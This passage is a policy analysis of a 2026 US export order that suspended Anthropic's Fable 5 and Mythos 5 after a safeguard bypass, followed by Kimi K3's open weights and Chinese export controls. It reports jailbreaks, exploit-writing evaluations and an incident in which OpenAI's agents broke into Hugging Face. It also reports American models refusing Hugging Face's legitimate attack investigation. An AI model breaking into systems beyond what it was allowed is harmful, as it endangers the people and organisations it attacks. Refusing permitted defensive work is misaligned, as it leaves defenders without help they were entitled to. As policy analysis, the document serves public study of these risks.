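The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. After they bypassed one of Fable's safeguards, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain why this risk required a ban on all foreigners. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions unconfirmed, anonymous claims that officials feared a China-linked group would use the bypass to reach Mythos.

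Officials also criticised the company's conduct. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. He accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

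Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the bypass was narrow and that the flaws were minor and already known. After further tests, Anthropic reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Fable's filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and Anthropic said that the bypass had reached no further than this margin.

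If those tests are right, what Amazon found added almost no risk, because an attacker could have got the same help from an older model. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

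The government's better argument is that someone might next have found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic itself expected to happen eventually. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5. But officials could have known all this before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

The complaint about Anthropic's conduct is harder to judge. The same person said the administration had contacted the company on 12 June. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had only hours to respond. In its statement that evening, the company did not mention a request to withdraw the model. The Pentagon's blacklisting also gave people reason to doubt the government's motives, especially after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no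 plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

### How one letter imposed a licence requirement

BIS can privately inform a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule, and BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a guide by another law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic:

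- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

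The first ground covers a short list of countries, but the order also applied to Canadians and Germans. Members of Congress asked about the second ground, specifically whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process the law requires for identifying such technologies. Neither ground involved 4E091, the unenforced control on model weights.

A more basic difficulty was that an "is informed" letter can require a licence only for something that already counts as an export.

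### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Suppose a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle asks Fable why a program keeps crashing. The request goes to an American data centre, the model runs there, and an answer comes back. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might try to control.

| Possible export | Does the engineer's question involve one? | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
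| The model's weights | No, they stay in the data centre | The control would affect foreign employees who handle the weights, but not customers |
| Access to the running model | Yes, if access counts as releasing the model | BIS has long treated online use as a service |
| The answer | Only if it contains controlled technical information | Someone has to classify each answer |

BIS (2009) had already addressed similar questions about cloud computing, advising that renting out computing power was a service outside the export rules because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. It would still need a licence if it knew the service would directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles in certain countries.

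BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to programs that customers use online without downloading them. Foreign users send in their data and receive the results, so the seller exports no software. These opinions favour Anthropic but don't settle the matter. BIS noted in 2014 that such services might still involve an export of technology. Also, those customers were processing their own data, whereas an AI model can give users information they never had.

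The definition of a deemed export requires a release, which creates another problem for the government. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a release must reveal the technology and that potential access is not enough. The Canadian engineer sees an answer about a crashing program, but not Fable's weights, design or source code.

The government could reply that access lets foreigners copy a model's abilities through distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Harvard Law Review answers that skilled people can also reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat sharing object code as a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect because distillation is now a common way to build models, but distillation requires an enormous number of answers. The risk might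 justify limiting how much a customer can use a model, or banning groups of linked accounts, but it does not make answering one question about a crashing program an export of the whole model.

Anthropic had a possible defence, since the export rules exclude published software. According to Harvard Law Review, this defence is plausible because Fable was widely available. The defence looks weak for the model itself, because the public could use Fable but not obtain a copy.

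### Model outputs as controlled data

Under the third theory, it doesn't matter whether access releases the model, because the user plainly receives the answer. Export law defines technology by its content, as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a missile-guidance design is equally sensitive whether an engineer or a chatbot produces it.

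The article describes tests that the Law Reform Institute ran with help from an expert on the separate export rules for weapons. The testers asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without any jailbreak, about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that probably needed a licence in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the tests do not show how useful the information would be.

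A model's answer about hacking could also fall under the existing US controls on unpublished know-how for intrusion software. The exclusion for published information would exempt an answer that only repeated a public report, but not necessarily one that combined scattered facts into something new. An answer to one customer also doesn't count as published just because anyone could have asked the question.

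Under this theory, the company that runs a closed model would probably be the exporter. It could face civil penalties even if the user had tricked the model, because the government does not have to prove intent. An expert can take hours to decide whether a technical document needs a licence, but a chatbot has to respond within seconds. The decision may also depend on the recipient. In Just Security's example, sending information to a Canadian in Canada might need no licence, while sending the same information to a Russian in Russia might be illegal.

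Even if the theory is correct, it does not justify the June order. Lutnick required a licence for the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled information that they might produce. Most requests to Fable had nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Existing law could support a narrower control on particular answers for users in particular countries, but it only weakly supports a ban on all foreign access.

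The government could instead have tried sanctions law, which the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the government from using that law to block "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

### The lawsuit and Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes legal software and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of what the company was asking the court to stop. No ruling had been reported by early December.

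Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had written to Lutnick on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked 12 questions, including whether other public models had the same ability and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. They wanted answers by 26 June, but there is no known public reply.

Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) describes it as still moving through Congress on 30 July, and there is no sign that it has become law since.

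Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS does not yet have this power. That is a reasonable inference but not proof, since Congress sometimes passes laws to clarify powers an agency may already have. The bill is also mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that they cannot buy.

The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act would not have authorised the June order. The Office of Sen. McCormick (2025) says it covers people and companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who use cloud services such as servers, processors and storage to reach items on the Commerce Control List. Most foreign users of Fable are from other countries, and the model was not on the list. IAPS's paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends a broader definition of cloud services.

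### Why a rule about nationality stopped everyone

An online service can estimate a customer's location from their internet address, though people can disguise it, but the service has no similar way to estimate citizenship. If it relied on location, an American in Toronto would be wrongly blocked and a Canadian in Seattle wrongly allowed. Before the order, companies also had little reason to ask about citizenship, since BIS had told cloud providers in 2009 that they did not need to.

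Business customers made the problem harder. A bank might build Fable into a program that thousands of employees use through a single account. Anthropic can identify the bank, but only the bank knows which employees are foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for software that could send requests to the models automatically, and to check whether foreign employees or contractors could use it. A company could easily have missed a connection that an engineer set up months earlier to use whichever Claude model was newest.

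To keep Fable available, Anthropic would have needed to:

1. collect proof of citizenship or permanent residence from every individual user;
2. get each business customer to check its own staff and contractors;
3. block anyone who had not passed a check;
4. keep checking, because people change jobs, share accounts and steal logins.

Even a check that caught 99% of foreign users would have let a million through if there had been 100 million of them, a hypothetical figure. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, so a company with only hours to act had a strong reason to shut down completely.

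Anthropic could probably have checked the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations much faster than it could have checked the public, but those organisations employ foreigners too. The second letter solved this by exempting the foreign employees of approved partners. It also restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein had warned that excluding them could keep out some researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

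Nationality is also a poor guide to danger. The order covered a nurse in Norway, but a Chinese spy with an American front company or a stolen American login might have passed a citizenship check. If the worry was military intelligence in particular countries, Anthropic could have blocked connections from those countries and investigated suspicious accounts. Spies could have evaded those measures too, but most honest customers would have kept their access.

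### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic said it had recalled a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Customers could still use its other models, and Willison received an error message with instructions to switch to Opus 4.8. Customers therefore lost whatever advantage Fable had over the next-best model and had to switch at short notice. That might have been trivial for someone drafting emails, but a company that had built a product around Fable could have lost customers.

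Spencer Fane points out that ordinary contracts did not handle this kind of interruption well. They often give customers a small refund for a brief technical failure and let them leave after a long one, but an 18-day government shutdown falls between the two. The firm suggests that contracts state who pays and how quickly the supplier must provide another model. This may be sensible, but it would make every AI contract more expensive to negotiate, even for models the government never restricts.

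Defenders lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the order hurt the people who prevent cyberattacks, even though it was meant to prevent them too. The damage may have been limited, because Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected, which should have included the earlier Mythos Preview. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unfixed because of the order.

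Allies had less protection than American companies. The first partners to regain Mythos 5 were American, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners at the end of June. Axios reports that losing access had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

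TechnoLlama, a technology-law blog, predicted that other governments would respond by trying to build their own leading models, because access to American ones might depend on a passport. That would take years and a great deal of money, and most countries would probably fail. But a hospital or ministry does not need the world's best model for most of its work, and it can reduce the risk of another shutdown by using an open-weight model or a supplier from a different country. (China's draft export controls of October 2026 take the opposite approach to Washington's June order and leave online access alone.)

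### What the order may have achieved

Fable was unavailable to everyone for 18 days, so nobody could use a jailbreak of it to attack anyone. The pause might have prevented serious harm if someone had been close to finding a universal jailbreak, but there is no public evidence that anyone was.

The order also gave Anthropic a strong reason to improve its safeguards quickly. The company trained a new classifier and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so honest users still face some disruption. It was a much narrower remedy than a worldwide shutdown. The government could have tried to require it first, although officials say they had asked for a fix and Anthropic refused.

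Anthropic promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, more computing power for official tests, and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. Some of this extended work that had been going on for nearly two years, so the order cannot take credit for all of it. The company also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

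- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would have scored very low on the first question. An agreed scale could keep officials and companies from repeating the same argument in the next emergency. But the companies drafting the scale have an interest in low scores, so the government would need to test the jailbreaks itself.

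The threat of another order may affect developers more than the written commitments do. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks both a trusted way to assess a model's risks and proportionate remedies. Lutnick's final letter did not set criteria for a new shutdown or give Anthropic a right to a hearing. A developer therefore has a strong reason to agree to whatever officials ask, even when it thinks they are wrong. That could prevent a reckless release, but it could also make companies reluctant to refuse unreasonable or political demands.

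On 2 September Lutnick said that the administration now trusted Anthropic. "They've done what we asked," he told Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

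## Kimi K3 and open weights from another jurisdiction

On 16 July 2026, 15 days after Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service. It published the model's weights on 27 July. The US government had cut off access to Fable by sending a letter to one American company, but it had no such power over Moonshot.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* called it the first open model of that class and conceded that it still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reported that within a day K3 had displaced Fable at the top of one ranking for website programming. A foreign company that lost access to Fable in June could have switched to K3 in July for much of its ordinary work and kept its copy permanently.

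### The British and American test

A hacker would have found K3 a much worse substitute. AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran two main tests on the model together and published their results four days before the weights came out (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets towards working exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The second test, The Last Ones, is a small practice network that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete, in April. A full attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

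| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones in 10 runs | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the American average on ExploitBench. The benchmark gives credit for partial progress, which is how K3 could score 32% without completing an exploit. K3 still did better than the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June. GLM-5.2 scored 24% and reached step 11 of the network attack on average.

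K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can at least occasionally take over a small, badly defended network without human help. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The practice network also had a deliberate way in, no penalty for setting off alarms and no defenders, whereas a real company might have noticed one of the nine failed attempts.

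K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. The two institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would have given less help than the table suggests. The difference in how much K3 and those public versions would help an attacker was therefore smaller than the difference in ability.

UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the tests they could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability only on ExploitBench.

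### Leakage measured in months

If open models eventually match the closed ones, a restriction on a closed model buys time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. One way to define it is

> lag at release = date the open weights appear − date a closed model first reached the same level

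Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and K3's weights appeared on 27 July. Measured by one complete attack on The Last Ones, the lag was 111 days. That probably understates the lag, because the best American models completed the attack in most of their runs, and an attacker who needs a reliable tool would have had to wait longer.

Broader comparisons give lags of between two and seven months.

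| Estimate | Ability measured | Open models | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The leaders since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

The October figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The December figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which compares scores on an index that combines many tests. By the same method, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

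The two estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities. K3, for example, was close to the best models at programming but much further behind at hacking. Epoch AI found a shorter lag on general ability in May than it later found on hacking. The estimates also cover different models, since Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, after Epoch AI's October estimate.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor the closed model it had matched had changed. If no other open model had overtaken K3, its lag would have grown from 95 days to 195 by the day K3.1 Pro replaced it.

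Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use. This suits a comparison of products but understates the head start of defenders who get a model early, as Glasswing's members did. The choice of tests can also shift the estimated gap by several months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and puts open models 4–6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8–10 months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, sometimes unintentionally, because its questions turn up in training data.

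AISI had found that open models lagged by 6–10 months on hacking through most of 2025, so its July figure suggested that they were catching up. But AISI warned that the figure was not a prediction of how quickly open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

By September, open-weight models had matched at least part of Mythos Preview's hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, reported that Z.ai's new open-weight model could also build complete exploits by itself. In the researchers' simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of cases but never worked against the protected versions of Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking after examining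 it.

Such a model can use defenders' own fixes to write attacks. Firefox's developers publish repairs to the browser's code before users receive the update that contains them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October report on an Epoch AI test in which GLM-5.3 used these repairs to write working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. The head start that staged access gives defenders is therefore much less useful if they find flaws quickly but deliver the fixes slowly.

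### Who can run a model this large

Anyone can download K3, but hardly anyone can run it at home. According to Moonshot AI, the model has 896 blocks of weights, called experts, and uses 16 at a time. This greatly reduces the calculation for each word but not the memory required, because the next word may need different experts.

> memory for the weights = 2.8 × 10^12 parameters × bytes per parameter

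At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 5.6 terabytes of memory, which would fill 70 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compressing them to half a byte per parameter reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, or 18 chips, not counting the memory needed for the user's text. Renting 18 chips would cost $54 an hour, assuming a price of $3 per chip per hour.

The hardware needed to run K3 rules out a teenager with a gaming computer and makes a private copy expensive for a small hospital, but a spy agency, a bank or a successful criminal gang could still run it. The American rule on Chinese companies' use of data centres starts at about 760 H100s, so it would not prevent a Chinese customer from renting enough chips to run K3.

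Most users will instead pay a hosting company by the amount of text processed. The host becomes a new control point because it can monitor requests and close accounts, which the developer cannot do. But an attacker can choose a host that does neither. K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if their annual revenue exceeds $20 million. This gives Moonshot some control over large, law-abiding hosts, but not over criminal ones.

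Hosted access is also cheap. AISI estimated that a long attempt on its practice network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's older Opus models. If K3 costs as much as GLM-5.2 and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, at a cost of about $1,000.

Running a model of any given ability will also require less hardware over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. K3 itself will not shrink, but a later model with the same abilities may run on a desktop computer.

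### Moonshot removes some of the hacking data

Moonshot announced K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, on 24 October and said it had reduced the model's ability to attack computers (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot had noticed that hacking ability rose as it trained the model further, and traced this to security material in two stages of training. It removed that material from both stages before the open release and kept the general programming tasks.

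The company then compared versions trained with and without the material, giving each three attempts at writing exploits for recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered one 81.0%. Filtering doubled the failure rate, but a model that solves four-fifths of such tasks is still very useful to an attacker. Filtering seems to have worked less well here than in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on biology, probably because writing an exploit uses many of the same skills as writing and repairing ordinary code.

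Moonshot's main defence is about marginal risk. It says an open release should not extend what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that defenders need open models to check old code that nobody else reviews. But the comparison with closed models leaves out their safeguards. An attacker whom Anthropic blocks or bans gains a lot from an open model with the same ability, even if it arrives three months later. A comparison with GLM-5.3, which anyone could already download, would support Moonshot better, though each new release could then be used to justify the next.

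### Did Moonshot copy American models?

Shortly before the weights came out, the White House accused Moonshot of building K3 with banned Nvidia chips and answers taken from American models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had built a platform for large-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

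Kratsios also made the more specific claim that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5. The dates make it unlikely that this contributed much to K3. Anthropic released Fable five weeks before K3 appeared, and the June order kept Fable offline for about half of that time. Moonshot would have had to collect Fable's answers, train on them and test the result in the days that remained. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, concluded that Fable "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". The timing does not rule out distillation of earlier American models.

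Moonshot denied copying and credited its own inventions. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) lists them, including a new training algorithm and changes to how the model keeps track of earlier text. These could explain a large gain in efficiency, but a company can invent a better design and also train it on answers from another company's model. 佘 also notes that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is some evidence that Moonshot can make progress without distillation, although it could have used answers it collected earlier, and outsiders don't know how well the defences work.

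The most persuasive doubts that distillation can explain away K3's performance come from people with little reason to defend Moonshot, such as Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI. If Ball is right, American companies could block every suspicious account and still face a strong open competitor a few months later. Distillation may well have saved Moonshot time and money, but the public evidence does not show how much.

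### What an import rule could stop

The allegations led to proposals to keep Chinese models out of the United States. On 27 July, the day Moonshot released the weights, 179 AI companies published a letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the letter's request for continued access to "open models already available worldwide, with proportionate safeguards".

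Anthropic did not sign the letter. It replied in a blog post that it opposed a blanket ban on open weights, but wanted to prevent companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models, and wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. These policies would weaken some of its cheapest competitors. Many of the letter's signatories build products on those competitors' models, so they also had an interest in the outcome.

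Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* sets out a plan in three stages:

1. CAISI tests Chinese models soon after release and publishes the results. A budget of $60 million a year would pay for regular tests.
2. The government turns the tests into standards for weaknesses such as hidden back doors. These would begin as voluntary guidance and later become conditions of government contracts.
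3. The Commerce Department bars American companies from hosting models that fail, or from sending requests to their developers' servers in China.

For the last stage, the department could use its powers over foreign communications technology, and two earlier bans could serve as examples. In 2024 it banned the products of one company, the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky, because Russian law could force the firm to help the intelligence services. In 2025 it banned a category of technology for internet-connected cars from any supplier under Chinese or Russian control.

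A rule of this kind would make sense when the danger is to American users. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with serious flaws when a request mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. A ban on hosting the model would protect American customers because they would otherwise run the flawed code.

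A ban on hosting K3 in the United States would do very little against someone who uses the model as a weapon. A criminal in another country can download K3, run it there and attack an American hospital. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 70 of 100 attacks using K3 come from abroad, 20 from Americans with their own copies and 10 from Americans who use American hosts. A perfect ban on hosting affects only the last 10. If half of those attacks move to a foreign host, the ban has prevented five attacks, while every honest customer of the American hosts has lost access to the model.

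Some of those customers are defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help them reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Uren recounts that commercial American models refused, because the records contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which kept its confidential records in-house, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Better vetting by American providers would have prevented the refusals, but using their models would still have meant sending those records outside the company.

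*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control before anyone can sell it in the United States. This is fairer than a rule based on nationality, and it would give developers a reason to submit their models early. But a developer that doesn't need American customers can publish without passing. Sanctions and tighter chip controls might slow its next model, but they cannot affect the one already online. A government has to act before publication to stop weights like K3's from spreading, and the only government with direct authority over Moonshot was China's.

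### China's draft controls

Chinese leaders had been promoting open models while worrying about them. The day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", and in the same speech called for monitoring and early warning. According to The Wire China, the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai nine days earlier to discuss ways to limit foreign access to their best models, including a ban on publishing them.

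The ministry chose something milder. On 16 October it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, partly to prevent the misuse of systems that can write malicious software by themselves. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, describes the details, which come from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV:

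- Companies could not export models trained on "core data", China's most protected category, and would face restrictions on models trained on "important data", whatever their size.
- They could not export AI agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work.
- The list also sets thresholds for large models: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world.

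K3 is well above the limit on parameters. The top-ten test avoids the problem of compute thresholds going out of date, because it moves whenever the best models improve. But a model that can break into a power company would no longer meet the test once ten better models overtook it, even though it would be no less dangerous. Officials would also have to choose a ranking, and K3's results show how much a model's position depends on whether the ranking measures programming or hacking.

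The draft controls would apply when a company transfers restricted technology or deploys a restricted model abroad, for example on a customer's servers in Indonesia, but not when a customer there uses the same model through an API, website or app. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that licensing would be simpler for open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own data centres overseas. Technology already in the public domain, including K3, would be exempt.

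The table compares this with the two American attempts to control models directly.

| What the developer does | US weights rule, January 2025 | US order, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sends weights to a foreign company | Licence for the most advanced closed models, with exceptions for favoured places | Licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence for restricted models; ban on those trained on core data |
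| Publishes new weights | No licence | Not addressed | Simplified licence for restricted models |
| Lets a foreigner use the model online | No licence | Licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No licence |

China's draft would require a Chinese developer to get permission before publishing a restricted model, a step that nobody can undo. The process would be easier than for a private transfer, but the draft appears to avoid the perverse incentive to publish that the American weights rule created.

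The exemption for online access is safe only if providers use the control it leaves them. Before Moonshot released K3's weights, the British and American testers found that the model's safeguards allowed offensive work. A foreign hacker could therefore have got help from a Chinese service without anything the draft would count as an export. Washington also worries more than Beijing about API access because competitors can use it to distil American models. Chinese developers have less to lose from distillation while they are still behind.

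The line also has commercial reasons behind it. Chinese companies attract foreign customers with low prices and open weights, and requiring a licence for every API user would destroy much of that business. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, who said the list would stop other countries from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology.

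Companies had to register certain transfers from the day the ministry published the draft. Within about a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad, according to the CCTV-linked account. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than two weeks later, and public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. The early approvals suggest that Beijing does not intend to end open releases now. But the licence would let officials stop a later release, leaving foreign users with K3.1 Pro but without its successor.
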